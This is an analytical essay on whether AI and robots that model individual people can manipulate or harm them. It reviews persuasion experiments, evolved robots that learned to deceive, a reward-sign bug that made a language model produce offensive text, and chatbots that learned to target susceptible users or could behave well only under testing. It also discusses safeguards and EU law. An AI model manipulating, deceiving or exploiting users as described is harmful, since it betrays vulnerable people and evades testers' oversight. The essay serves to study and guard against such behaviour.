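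The 81% figure overstates what the personal data contributed, because it also includes the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4, which did somewhat better than humans even without the data. The data did seem to matter, since GPT-4 with personal data significantly outperformed every other condition, including GPT-4 without the data, according to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024).

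A much larger set of experiments found a far smaller effect. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults and had 19 language models try to change their minds on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. In some conditions, the researchers gave the model the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it. In others, they also used nine demographic and political facts to train the model or to select its replies. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point.

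| Change to the model | Points added to its persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Personal information about the participant | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| An instruction to provide facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Selecting the reply that a second model predicts will persuade best | 2.32 (open models), 0.63 (commercial models) |

For comparison, a model instructed only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.34 points. Personalisation probably had a real but very small effect, with a plausible range of 0.22 to 0.64 points. With commercial models, its effect was also not much smaller than that of selecting replies. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) therefore goes slightly too far in calling personalisation "ineffective" in this research.

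Two experiments published in 2026 included all three versions of a message that a good test needs. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed Americans six social media posts that asked for donations to cancer charities. Each participant could split a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the other half. Some posts addressed the participant's own age group, gender, politics and religiosity, some addressed the opposite kind of person, and some were generic. In the opposite version, an older, religious, conservative man might read an appeal to young, left-wing, non-religious women.

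In the first experiment, with 658 participants, accurate posts did not raise significantly more money than generic ones, while wrong ones reduced donations. The second experiment had 642 participants and produced this result:

| Measure in the second experiment | Accurate | Wrong | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the bonus given to each charity, all posts | 13.7% | 11.0% | 11.1% |
| Rated persuasiveness of GPT-4.5's posts (out of 7) | 4.93 | 4.55 | 4.94 |

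The donations suggest that accurate knowledge helps, though the gain was only about a quarter of a cent per appeal. The ratings suggest that it adds nothing and that mistakes hurt. GPT-4.5's posts were the same in both experiments, but the second used new human writers, who wrote for people like themselves. Their posts may explain why a gain appeared only in the second experiment, although the gain did not differ significantly between human and AI posts.

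Vonschallen and colleagues summarise an online experiment that is more favourable to personalisation. A GPT-4 chatbot advised 113 people on allocating resources in fitness, nutrition and investment tasks. When it had more information about them, they moved their allocations further towards its recommendations. The information included demographics, earlier conversations and each person's tendency to conform, which is close to an estimate of how easily they give in. The chatbot received all of this together, so the experiment can't show which part helped. The researchers regard the result as preliminary because the sample was small for the number of conditions.

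### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they use different baselines. Salvi's best-known figure compares GPT-4 with a human, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues compare a model that has personal data with one that doesn't. Caffier and colleagues mention a more extreme case, a preprint by White and colleagues in which personalised conversations with a chatbot increased donations compared with unpersonalised conversations about an unrelated topic. Talking about charity might have been enough to produce that increase.

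A model "without personal data" can still learn about a person during a conversation. In Hackenburg's experiments, people exchanged an average of seven turns with the AI and could easily reveal their opinions and reasons while arguing. The personalised models received much of that information in advance, but the others could learn it during the conversation. Advance knowledge might matter more for a single post, because the model has no replies to learn from. It might also matter more if it concerned something that people don't reveal in an argument, such as how readily they conform.

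How much a profile adds also depends on the topic and the outcome measured. Political opinions seem to respond strongly to information. In Hackenburg's experiments, each additional factual claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion. If one set of facts convinces most people, a profile adds little. Giving away money may depend more on whether the appeal seems to come from someone who shares the reader's values. Caffier's second experiment shows that researchers can reach different conclusions about the same posts depending on whether they count donations or ask how convincing the posts were.

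### From changing opinions to exploiting weaknesses

None of this research tests whether a robot could keep its owner at home more effectively by knowing what she is afraid of. How much this knowledge would help depends on how much people differ. For example, an appeal might succeed with 50% of the people it suits and 30% of the others. If the same appeal suits 90% of people, a robot that uses it on everyone will succeed 48% of the time, and knowing which appeal suits each person would add only 2 percentage points. If people divide equally among five kinds of appeal, a robot that always uses the same one will succeed 34% of the time, and knowing which suits each person would add 16 points.

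Knowing the individual probably helps a robot more when it exploits fear, because a warning about burglars may worry one person and mean nothing to another. The small effect of personal data in political persuasion is therefore a poor guide to what a robot could do with a fear. Guilt about leaving someone behind is much more common, which would explain why companion apps can exploit it with stock messages. A robot that is affectionate towards everyone might also get lonely people attached to it without knowing who they are. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports earlier research in which personalised AI had no detectable effect on social and emotional health, while AI that sought a relationship with its users had some effect on their attachment.

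Exploiting a person's habits may not involve persuasion. A robot can delay its owner in the hallway only if it is there when she leaves, and people leave at different times. An accurate model of her habits is clearly more useful for this than a wrong one, but experiments that measure opinions can't estimate how much more useful.

An average can also hide large effects on a few people. Hackenburg's 0.43 points could mean that personal data moved everyone by that much, or that it moved one person in a hundred by 43 points and nobody else. The second would be much more worrying, especially since chatbots in simulation have learned to single out susceptible users. A robot would also have months to learn what works on its owner, whereas these experiments used a single conversation or a few short messages.

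The closest experiment to date used people's bodily reactions. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wore a virtual reality headset and talked to a GPT-4 chatbot that argued against their opinions. The chatbot received heart rate and pupil measurements from the headset in two of each person's four conversations, one before the researchers disclosed this and one after. Before the disclosure, participants rated the chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness with the measurements and 2.33 without them. Counting conversations both before and after the disclosure, they shifted towards its position in 25 of 47 with the measurements and 12 of 46 without.

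These effects are large, but the chatbot that received the measurements also received extra instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. An earlier check suggests that a visible change required both. Judges saw signs of emotional adaptation in 251 of 252 judgements when the chatbot had both, in 38 when it had only the instructions and in 7 when it had only the measurements.

With the measurements, about 68% of the chatbot's replies contained a question, compared with 92% without them, so it apparently argued more. As in the physiotherapy dialogues, the information may have made it sound more confident. Another person's heart rate might have had the same effect, but nobody tested whether the data had to come from the right person.

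### The experiment that nobody can run, and a milder one

A direct test would identify what lonely people fear, let robots in their homes use that knowledge to keep them from their friends, and compare the results with those of robots that had the wrong information or none. Research ethics committees would have good reason to refuse, and they would be most protective of the people who could tell researchers the most. Committees usually require that participants know enough about an experiment to consent to it, and allow researchers to hide its purpose only if the risk is low and they explain it afterwards. Participants who knew beforehand that the robot would exploit their loneliness would be on their guard, which would spoil the test. If they didn't know, the robot could damage friendships that a later explanation would not repair.

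The limits in Wei's experiment show what a committee may accept. The researchers hid their use of the measurements only in the first two of four conversations, chose everyday topics and avoided personal decisions about health, money or safety. Participants could stop a conversation at any time, and the researchers explained everything at the end.

A robot experiment within similar limits could still be informative. Pepper could use the tasks from Vonschallen's pilot, such as dividing imaginary money among charities, where a bad decision harms nobody. In a first session, it would try several kinds of appeal on each participant, including figures, stories, what other people chose and what would make the robot happy, and record how much each one changed the participant's decision. In a second session, the robot would use each participant's own record with one group, a stranger's record with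 another, and whichever appeal had worked best on average with a third. The third group provides a fairer comparison than a robot that picks appeals at random, because a company without personal data would also use its best general script.

If researchers swapped records between pairs of participants, the robot would use each record twice, once on the person it described and once on a stranger. The two groups would hear the same mix of appeals and differ only in whether those appeals were based on the listener's own record. If a stranger's record worked almost as well as a participant's own, people would be too alike for individual knowledge to matter much, at least for these appeals.

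The experiment would need about 170 people in each group, or roughly 510 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in compliance from 40% to 55%. It would need about 1,100 per group to detect an effect as small as the gain in donations in Caffier's second experiment. Researchers could use fewer people if every participant met all three versions in varying order, although participants might then become wary of the later ones. If a robot study with 20 people per group found no benefit from personalisation, that would be very weak evidence that there is none.

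A competitive game could similarly test how much a robot gains from knowing a person's habits. The robot would watch a player's earlier rounds, another player's rounds, or none, and then race her to one of several spots for a few points. Wagner and Arkin's simulated robot escaped more often when it had information about its opponent's sensors, but a human player could notice that the robot was anticipating her and change her routine. The game would show how quickly she did so and how much of the robot's advantage remained.

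## Whether a model of the person is a precondition for malice

Experiments can measure how much a robot gains from knowing someone, but Vanderelst and Winfield make a stronger claim in their paper on the shell-game robots. They hold that a robot needs such knowledge to harm a person effectively, and that good helpers will have it anyway. Their argument has three steps:

1. Harming someone effectively requires knowledge of her weaknesses, preferences, desires and emotions.
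2. A robot that helps people well will eventually need a basic understanding of the same things.
3. Building the helper therefore also supplies the means of harming her, and the better the robot understands her, the more scope there is for abuse.

Whether this makes the model a precondition for malice depends on what "precondition" means. Malice cannot occur without a *necessary* condition, and a *sufficient* condition guarantees it. An *enabling* condition makes malice possible or easier, but something else must also be present, and malice may arise in other ways. For example, a match can enable a forest fire, but most matches never start one, and lightning can start one too.

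Vanderelst and Winfield start from the claim that malice requires a model of the person, and conclude that building ethical robots "necessarily facilitates" (2016 version) or "inevitably enables" (2018 version) building unethical ones. They don't claim in either version that knowledge of a person makes a robot malicious. Their conclusion could be true even if the opening claim were false, because such knowledge can help one harmful robot even if another doesn't need it.

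### Harm without a model of the person

Several of the robots described above could hinder or harm people without knowing anything about them individually. A robot that gives everyone the same plea not to switch it off delays some of them, an endearing shape may distract an owner from the camera behind it, and a robot parked in a doorway blocks anyone who comes along. *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (Cave, Nyrup and colleagues, 2018) mentions a simpler machine, a cash dispenser designed to steal its users' bank details. It needs no model of its victims, because they hand over the details by using it.

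A defender of the argument could answer that somebody still had to understand people. Whoever wrote the plea knew that listeners tend to feel pity, so the knowledge was the designer's rather than the robot's. This answer works less well for robots whose deceptive behaviour nobody designed.

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, placed groups of ten simulated robots in an arena with a food source and a poison source. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. Each robot gained a point for every moment it spent at the food and lost one for every moment at the poison. It could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. Only eight robots could fit around the food, so a robot that attracted others there risked losing its place.

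Each robot's controller was a neural network with 30 adjustable numbers, which used the robot's sensor readings to directly set its wheel speeds and switch its light on or off. It stored nothing about the other robots and made no predictions about them. The numbers started as random values. After each round, a program selected successful robots, mixed and slightly altered their numbers, and used the results for the next generation. It repeated this 500 times.

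The researchers varied how the program formed the groups and how it selected robots for breeding:

| Robots in a group | Robots selected for breeding | Effect of having lights on the group's foraging |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | From the best groups | Better |
| Identical | The best individuals | Better |
| Unrelated | From the best groups | Better |
| Unrelated | The best individuals | Worse |

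In the three conditions where lights improved foraging, some populations evolved to light up near the food and approach blue light, while others evolved to light up near the poison and mostly avoid blue light. When unrelated robots competed as individuals, they evolved to light up far from the food, yet in 17 of 20 runs they still tended to approach the light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that blue light was a useful clue early on, when robots flashed at random and many gathered at the food. Later robots could exploit this attraction by lighting up elsewhere.

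The same kind of network became honest or deceptive depending on what the selection rule rewarded, much as the same prediction software in the shell game helped or misled depending on its objective. Unlike the shell-game assistant, which predicted what its partner would do, these robots made no predictions.

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, looked more closely at how such robots come to withhold information. They again had unrelated simulated robots compete as individuals, this time with 33 numbers per controller. They measured how well the direction of the blue light revealed the direction of the food, from 0 (no information) to 1 (perfect information). This measure rose to 0.12 by the 16th generation, as robots got better at finding the food and stayed there flashing. It then fell sharply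 over the next 30 generations as they evolved to turn off their lights near the food.

The concealment never became complete. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of the robots never lit up near the food, but 11.2% lit up there more than half the time. Mitri and colleagues explain that as the light became less informative, other robots responded to it less, so a robot lost less by shining, which weakened the evolutionary pressure to stop.

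The robot could not use its 33 numbers to predict any particular rival, and it would go on behaving the same way if its rivals began to avoid blue light. One could still call the numbers a hidden model of the rivals, because turning off its light helps the robot only if rivals follow the light. Selection took the place of a model by testing thousands of controllers and keeping those that happened to suit the way other robots behaved. If effective harm always depends on knowledge of the victim, that knowledge can be spread so thinly across a designer or a selection process that the robot itself has none.

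The better reply is that the plea, the blocked doorway and the misleading light are general harms that work on whoever is there. Vanderelst and Winfield's list of weaknesses, desires and emotions suggests harm fitted to one person, such as choosing the remark that will hurt a particular woman most. A robot with no information about her might find that remark by luck, but not reliably. It could experiment, but it would have to keep track of what worked, and that record would be a model of her. This reply supports only the much narrower claim that a robot needs a model of someone to reliably harm her in a way fitted to her. It can still harm her without one.

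None of these counterexamples involves malice as defined earlier, seeking harm for its own sake. The evolved robots misled others because doing so left more food for themselves, and the robot in the doorway may have no objective that concerns people at all. A malicious robot has to rank a person's harm as good, so its objective needs some measure of how that person is doing. The aggressive shell-game robot's measure was just its partner's distance from the wrong button.

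Malice therefore requires a model of the victim, but the model can be crude or mistaken, because a robot needs far less knowledge to aim at harm than to cause it. Suppose that a robot's objective is to make its owner's evenings as unpleasant as possible, and that it has wrongly concluded that she hates tea. It will bring her a cup every night. The robot is malicious by the definition used here, even though she enjoys the tea.

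### Whether a helper needs the same knowledge

Good helpers also don't always need to understand people's weaknesses and emotions. Cave and colleagues point out that cash machines, factory robots and driverless metro trains already behave acceptably without ethical reasoning, because their designers built in suitable limits. Even a household robot can do useful work with only part of this understanding. Patel and Chernova's system for tidying and fetching, for example, learned a simulated user's goals without estimating her feelings.

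According to Cave and colleagues, machines may need ethical reasoning when duties conflict and designers cannot list every situation in advance. Their example is a care robot that must judge whether reminding a patient to take her medicine is proper care or undue paternalism. A robot would probably judge this better if it knew what the patient valued and how she reacted to reminders. The claim that a robot needs to know about a person to help them is therefore most convincing for the ambitious robots that Vanderelst and Winfield have in mind.

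Even for those robots, the two kinds of knowledge overlap only partly. A robot can remind its owner to take her tablets without knowing that she gives in to a sad voice. Knowing this might help it get her to take them more often, so even people who mean well can be tempted to collect such knowledge.

Cave and colleagues accept that designers, hackers or coding errors could corrupt an ethical machine, and they cite the shell-game paper for the idea that ethical machines might be especially easy to corrupt. They also note that machines without ethical reasoning are open to error and abuse, and that adding it might make some of them more resilient. The relevant comparison is between robots with an ethical module and robots without one, and Vanderelst and Winfield believe the module makes things worse. They argue that ordinary driverless cars can also be hacked but are much harder to turn into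 weapons than cars whose behaviour depends on a few explicit ethical rules.

This is plausible for a design that keeps its whole objective in one line, but the experiment did not test it, because all three shell-game robots had the module. Cave and colleagues also warn that a machine that can give convincing moral reasons for its actions could use them to talk people into accepting harmful actions. The shell game could not have revealed this danger, since its robots did not speak.

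### Understanding someone without caring about them

A model of the person is not sufficient for malice. The helpful shell-game robot never gave its partner a false hint, even though it had everything the aggressive robot had, including the prediction that its partner would follow one.

Research on people supports the same separation. Psychologists distinguish understanding what someone feels (cognitive empathy) from sharing the feeling (affective empathy). They often describe people with psychopathy as responding weakly to others' distress although they can recognise it, though how well they recognise it seems to vary between individuals and tests. Such a person might exploit someone's fear because it is useful, without wishing to frighten them, which is closer to the subscription robot's harm for gain than to malice.

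*The emergence of human prosociality* notes that sadists can grasp how their victims feel and that they enjoy the suffering. The paper calls a motive to reduce someone else's welfare a "negative other-regarding concern". A good understanding of the victim does not restrain a sadist's cruelty and probably makes it more effective.

A person who understands someone well may therefore wish her well, be indifferent to her or wish her harm. The three shell-game objectives similarly count the partner's result positively, ignore it or count it negatively. The similarity is only in how knowledge relates to motive, because the robots did not feel anything about their partner.

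### Whether the aggressive robot is malicious

Whether a minus sign in front of the partner's score amounts to malice depends partly on what counts as an intention. On the *realist* account, one of two that Cave and colleagues describe, an intention requires real mental states and capacities such as understanding and consciousness. They think it unlikely that a Roomba vacuum cleaner has such intentions, because it doesn't understand what it is doing. The same seems true of the aggressive robot, since its program did not represent what losing would mean to anyone.

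On the *instrumentalist* account, a machine has beliefs and desires if describing it that way helps to explain its behaviour. The description "it wants its partner to lose" explains quite well why the aggressive robot gave false hints and passed up the reward. This description would be useful to a player who could not see the code, but an engineer who could see it would gain little, because the scoring formula gives the same predictions more exactly.

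The instrumentalist account makes it fairly easy to call the robot malicious, but little follows from the label. Cave and colleagues report that many philosophers do not think this weaker kind of intention is enough for important rights or responsibilities. If the robot had cost somebody money, calling it malicious would not shift the blame to it from the people who programmed it.

The aggressive robot also lacks much of what people usually mean by malice. *Schadenfreude*, an analysis of malicious joy on social media, describes the simplest form of the emotion as ill will towards another person, a resulting goal that they suffer some damage, and joy when they do. The robot has something like the goal, but without the ill will or the joy. It would treat any partner the same way, whereas ill will is usually directed at somebody in particular.

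Vanderelst and Winfield regard robots as tools and hold that people must always be responsible for them. The malice can lie with the designer too, as it does when a man programs a robot to torment his former wife. He has the ill will and knows what will hurt her, and the robot carries out his plan.

But people can be responsible for an aggressive machine without being malicious. Vanderelst and Winfield wrote the minus sign to make a point about ethical robots, and presumably felt no ill will toward the red robot that kept losing. Their main example of an unscrupulous manufacturer is a company that exploits vulnerable users for money, which they compare to Volkswagen's cheating in diesel emissions tests. Such a company would deserve blame for greed, so the harms they fear most from manufacturers would not be malicious in the strict sense, even though the same knowledge of users would make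 them possible.

### An objective reversed by mistake

An objective can also turn against people without anyone having planned it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI paper on training language models with human judgements, describes such an accident. In one task, the model learned to continue a piece of text in a positive tone. People judged samples of its writing, a second model learned to predict their judgements, and training pushed the first model towards text with a high predicted rating. A penalty kept the writing from drifting too far from natural language. In simplified form, the model maximised:

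total = predicted rating − penalty for unnatural language

While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing the whole total would have rewarded the model for unnatural language as well as for low ratings, and the paper says that such a mistake usually produces incoherent text. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The two reversals apparently cancelled each other out for that term, which left:

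total = − predicted rating − penalty for unnatural language

Training now pushed the model toward fluent text that people would rate as badly as possible. The team had told the raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so the model soon produced nothing else, even from innocent openings. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

This is good evidence that what a system learns in order to please people can also be used to offend them, although it involved a language model and not a robot. The ratings taught the model what to avoid, and the reversed objective made it produce exactly that. With less information about what people disliked, it would probably have produced milder text. However, it used what raters disliked in general and had no model of any individual reader.

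The accident also makes it harder to argue that the minus sign alone amounts to malice. The description "it is trying to be as offensive as possible" would have predicted the model's output very well, so on the instrumentalist account the model had an intention much like the aggressive robot's. Yet most people would call the model broken, not malicious, because nobody had wanted it to offend anyone and its only fault was a programming error. An engineer who found a reversed sign in a robot's code could not tell from the sign whether someone had put it there out of hatred, to prove a point or by accident.

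### Spite in apes and monkeys

Vanderelst and Winfield write that true malice probably exists only in humans and the great apes. They cite no research for this claim, and experiments with animals only partly support it.

In *Chimpanzees are vengeful but not spiteful* (Jensen, Call and Tomasello, 2007), captive chimpanzees could collapse a table to knock away the food on it. According to Live Science's *The Bright Side of Spite Revealed*, they did so half the time when another chimpanzee had stolen the food by sliding the table out of their reach. They almost never did so while they themselves were eating. They apparently did not collapse the table just because another chimpanzee was enjoying food that was out of their reach but had not been stolen from them. Jensen and colleagues concluded that chimpanzees retaliate against harmful acts but do not mind merely being worse off than others.

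An earlier experiment by Jensen suggests the same conclusion. The Max Planck Society's *In spite of ourselves* (2006) describes how a chimpanzee could pull a rope to deliver food either to another chimpanzee or to an empty room, and got nothing itself in either case. The animals behaved neither altruistically nor spitefully.

Chimpanzees do obstruct each other when they gain from it. In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) strategically manipulate their environment to deny conspecifics access* (Kaufhold, Sánchez-Amaro and colleagues, 2024), ten chimpanzees could change the path of a piece of food before releasing it. They redirected the food in 25.9% of trials when this took it out of a dominant chimpanzee's reach, but in only 9.6% when this brought it within reach. The task required them to predict what the rival could do, but not what it could see, so, like the robot in the doorway, they could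 keep something from a rival without working out what was in its mind.

Capuchin monkeys, which are not apes, seem more spiteful. Hathaway (2016), in *Monkeys express spite toward those who have more*, reports a Yale study in which capuchins pulled a rope to collapse a partner's food table, sometimes when the partner had done nothing wrong but had more food. This counts against limiting malice to humans and great apes, unless the monkeys were protesting the unequal share and did not care whether the partner suffered.

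Whether great apes are malicious depends on whether revenge counts as malice. A chimpanzee that collapses a thief's table does not get its food back, so it harms the thief without any immediate gain. But it is responding to a theft, and punishment can be useful. *The emergence of human prosociality* notes that in experiments where people pay into a common fund, contributions soon decline unless the players can punish those who contribute too little. Chimpanzees fit Vanderelst and Winfield's claim if revenge counts, but not if only unprovoked harm does. Jensen suggested in the Los Angeles Times article *In some ways, chimps found to behave better than humans* that spitefulness might be "a peculiarly human trait". The chimpanzee experiments also tested only one species of great ape.

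The evidence for humans is much clearer. In *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, Kimbrough and Reiss (2012) gave people repeated chances to harm anonymous strangers at no cost to themselves and without the victims being able to tell. Most people behaved consistently, and most either did no harm or did as much as they could.

A simple model, which is not taken from their paper, would produce this split. Suppose that a person maximises:

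total = own payoff + w × the other person's payoff

Here w is how much she cares about the other person. If harming him doesn't affect her own payoff, she gets the highest total by doing as much harm as possible when w = −0.01, and by doing none when w = +0.01. The size of w matters only when harming him reduces her own payoff. The experiment does not establish that people calculate this way, but the model suggests that even faint ill will could lead to maximum harm when the harm doesn't reduce their own payoff. The aggressive robot was in that position, because its objective gave no weight to its own reward and there was no penalty for pointing to the wrong button.

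## Safeguards and law

If a robot's objective determines whether it uses its knowledge of a person for or against her, protecting people depends partly on who can set or change that objective. Winfield (Robohub, 2018) named three sources of danger: an unscrupulous manufacturer, a user or technician who chooses bad settings, and an attacker. Another source is a reward that looks harmless but teaches software to manipulate people, as in the training experiments described earlier.

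### Manufacturers that profit from manipulation

Winfield sees no technical way to stop a manufacturer from building harmful behaviour into its own robots. Encryption and locked settings would only stop other people, including the robot's owner, from changing the objective the company gave it. He relies instead on manufacturers' fear of scandal and on voluntary standards such as BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots. Independent testing is therefore important, because there can be no scandal unless somebody discovers the behaviour.

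His comparison with Volkswagen suggests how testing could fail. The company programmed its diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run more cleanly during it, and researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. A robot might also behave well with testers, even if nobody had programmed it to cheat. The chatbots trained by Williams and colleagues manipulated only the susceptible 2% of their simulated users. If 2% of real people were susceptible, a panel of 50 randomly chosen testers would have a 36% chance of including none of them. The panel would need 149 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

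Testers can avoid this problem by playing susceptible users themselves. A law clinic at Sciences Po, a French university, did so for the European consumer organisation BEUC, testing three chatbots with profiles of vulnerable users. BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026) reports that Replika had strong guardrails but encouraged dependency. Character AI allowed deception and sexualised content. Snapchat's My AI limited its features for young people but still raised concerns.

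A home robot is harder to test this way because it may need months to learn what sways someone. Testers could shorten the process by giving two identical robots invented records, one of a woman who gives in to a sad voice and one of a woman who doesn't. If only the first robot starts to sound sad when a tester reaches for her coat, it is using the record to influence her. The test needs no vulnerable participants, but the manufacturer must give testers access to the robot's memory.

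### Users and technicians who change the settings

Winfield imagines a robot whose ethical rules are stored in a readable file that its user or a support engineer can edit. Either of them could push its behaviour outside acceptable limits, by mistake or on purpose. He proposes that robots have no adjustable ethics settings. In the shell-game robot, this would mean that no one could change the line of code that scores outcomes after the robot left the factory.

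Fixed settings also prevent the manufacturer from correcting its mistakes. If the company keeps the ability to change them through software updates, an attacker may be able to change them too. Andriella and colleagues want users and carers to have more control, including simple ways to pause, reset or override a robot. One compromise would be to let the owner reduce what the robot does, says or remembers, for example by turning off the sad voice. Nobody, including a technician, would be able to change whose interests the robot serves.

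This compromise does not resolve conflicts between what a person wants and what she needs. Andriella and colleagues mention a user with diabetes who wants to eat a lot of popsicles. They recommend that designers settle such cases beforehand with users, medical experts and ethicists, and warn that a robot that keeps overruling its user will make her feel controlled.

The person who controls the robot's settings may also be someone else in the household. A controlling husband could be the registered owner of a robot that his wife talks to every day. Fixed rules would prevent him from reversing the robot's objective, but he could still monitor her through an ordinary feature, such as its record of when she goes out. Andriella and colleagues list how to protect household members from one another among the open research questions.

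### Attackers

Locked menus offer little protection against someone who can rewrite the software. Winfield considers such tampering the most serious risk, because a single break-in could change the ethics settings of a whole fleet of driverless cars. He suggests protecting the rules with strong encryption and having the robot prove to a secure server that the rules are genuine. In the version he described in 2016, the server issues a "cryptographic ethics ticket", which the robot uses to enable its ethics functions.

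The proposals differ on what should happen if the check fails. In the preprint by Vanderelst and Winfield, the robot shuts down. In Winfield's 2018 article, it keeps operating without its ethical rules. Shutting down could be dangerous if the robot is helping someone out of bed, and an attacker could disable every robot in a care home by blocking the internet connection. If the robots keep operating, the same attack removes their ethical rules, which may be tolerable only if they don't need those rules to avoid hurting people.

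Winfield expects determined hackers to steal the authentication keys. Even when authentication works, a server can confirm that the rules are the manufacturer's, but not that the rest of the robot's information is true. If an attacker told the helpful shell-game robot that the wrong button was the correct one, it would point its partner to the penalty, even though its rules would pass every check. An attacker who can speak through a robot, as the operator did in the Ghent study, also does not need to change its ethical rules.

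### Objectives that reward manipulation by accident

Security measures do not correct a harmful objective. If the subscription robot has learned to plead because pleading increases its hours of use, encryption will protect that objective and the server will verify that it is genuine. The company has to change what it rewards the robot for. Rewarding trust, as Guo and colleagues did, might only replace pleading with flattery.

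Andriella and colleagues recommend judging a robot by whether it advances the user's goals, such as progress in rehabilitation. They would also restrict emotional appeals unless the user or another responsible person has explicitly allowed them. They want robots to keep trying alternatives instead of only repeating what worked before. A companion robot that always persuaded its owner to stay in, for example, could not learn whether she enjoyed going out. Unpredictability can distress some people, including some autistic children, so the researchers would introduce new behaviour gradually for them.

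One proposed example of a well-designed robot gives memory and attention exercises to older adults with mild cognitive impairment. It adapts the difficulty, reminders and encouragement to each person, stores only information relevant to the exercises, and explains its recommendations. Users can override it, and therapists check its model of each user for errors. The example is a thought experiment, so there are no results showing how well these precautions would work together.

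It is also hard to say what a companion robot should maximise instead of hours of use. Andriella and colleagues leave open how a robot could measure worthwhile engagement separately from how often people use it, how long they stay or how attached they become. If the company scored the robot by how often its owner went on outings she had said she wanted, pleading with her to stay would lower the score. But a robot that maximised outings might nag her to go out when she was ill.

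### Limits on data, disclosure and a way out

Limiting what a robot stores can reduce the harm regardless of who set its objective. If the robot does not keep a record of how its owner responds to different voices, it cannot choose a voice to suit her, and an attacker who breaks in will not find that information. Limiting the quantity of data would not be enough, because a record of her responses might need only a few dozen yes-or-no entries. The limit has to depend on what the data is for, so that the robot may record whether she took her tablets but not which tone made her give in. Even with this limit, the robot could still try to sway her with a plea it uses on everyone.

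Purpose limits are easier to define for a robot with one job. A robot that supervises exercises has little reason to keep a record of family quarrels, whereas almost anything might be relevant to a companion robot. Andriella and colleagues add that the privacy risk continues after the robot has gone, because the company may keep the robot's model of the user or reuse it for somebody else. They regard deletion when use ends as a basic obligation that much current work on personalised robots is poorly prepared to meet.

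Disclosure is cheaper for manufacturers, but it works only if people can act on what they learn. Berzuk and colleagues doubt that knowledge alone protects people from a robot's social cues, or that accepting the terms of use amounts to real consent. These contracts are usually "take it or leave it", and courts tend not to interfere with bad ones. The parents of an autistic child who needs a therapy robot may feel they have to accept whatever the company offers.

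These objections apply most strongly to a general notice that the robot has no feelings. More specific information might be more useful to the owner, such as a message that she stays in about twice as often when the robot sounds sad. Andriella and colleagues likewise want robots to reveal what they have inferred about people as well as what they have recorded, so that people can dispute it. Berzuk and colleagues suggest that designers who cannot avoid giving a false impression should at least limit it to something that matters little to the decision to use the robot.

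A company could also make its robot less humanlike. Tech Policy Press' *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design* proposes this as the default for chatbots and notes that some robot designers already do it. A companion can offer support without claiming to have had the same feelings as its user. A less humanlike design would rule out the line about missing her, but not a false claim that the buses are running late.

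An easy way to stop using the robot would prevent it from stretching a one-minute cancellation to ten minutes. Preventing the plea as well would require letting the owner cancel without the robot, such as by phone or on a web page where it cannot speak to her. Berzuk and colleagues describe a physical version of the same trap, a robot that can hand someone an object but cannot take it back.

Giving up a robot can do harm, as the distress of Replika's users suggests. People who have come to rely on a robot's decisions may lose confidence when they no longer have it, so Andriella and colleagues want designers to plan for its withdrawal and help users regain their independence. An owner should therefore be able to stop using a robot at once or, if she prefers, gradually.

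### Whether to build such robots at all

Winfield changed his mind about ethical robots, most clearly in what he wrote about driverless cars. In 2016, he thought there might be no choice but to give the cars ethics, and he wanted engineers to make those ethics impossible to hack. By 2018, he had "very serious doubts" about letting such safety-critical robots make ethical decisions, even with strong regulation, because somebody might tamper with them.

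Cave and colleagues object that simpler machines can be corrupted too, but they share some of his concern. A small error in one person's moral judgement affects a few people, while the same error in a widely sold machine could add up to serious harm. They conclude that if developers cannot manage such risks, regulators could restrict automated moral reasoning to settings where little can go wrong. This would allow a robot to decide whether to repeat a reminder, but perhaps not allow a car to decide how to behave in a crash.

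In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant ask whether developers of very advanced AI should avoid having it model people. They argue that human inspection is a less independent check on a system built to predict what humans approve of. They also worry that a small error could make a system with a detailed representation of what people value produce what people most want to avoid. The reversed sign in OpenAI's text experiment was an error of this kind. Kumar and Garrabrant accept that a system without models of people might be less useful, and that it could still pick up information about people indirectly.

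A care robot would be much less useful without a model of the person it cares for. Patients in cognitive training differ in ability, fatigue and motivation, and a robot that knew nothing about them would give everyone the same exercises. A robot that did not know when its owner normally took her tablets could not notice that she had missed them. These benefits are not guaranteed, since according to Andriella and colleagues, some older adults find it infantilising to have a companion robot imposed on them. But they are a good reason to restrict the model to what the task requires instead of abandoning it.

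Winfield's doubts and those of Kumar and Garrabrant concern different parts of a robot. A driverless car could have explicit ethical rules without a model of its individual passengers. The subscription robot has a detailed model of its owner but no ethical rules, so a decision not to build ethical robots would not have protected her.

### The EU's bans on manipulation and exploitation

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI for harmful manipulation, under Article 5(1)(a), and for the harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities, under Article 5(1)(b). According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, although responsibility for enforcement is split among many authorities.

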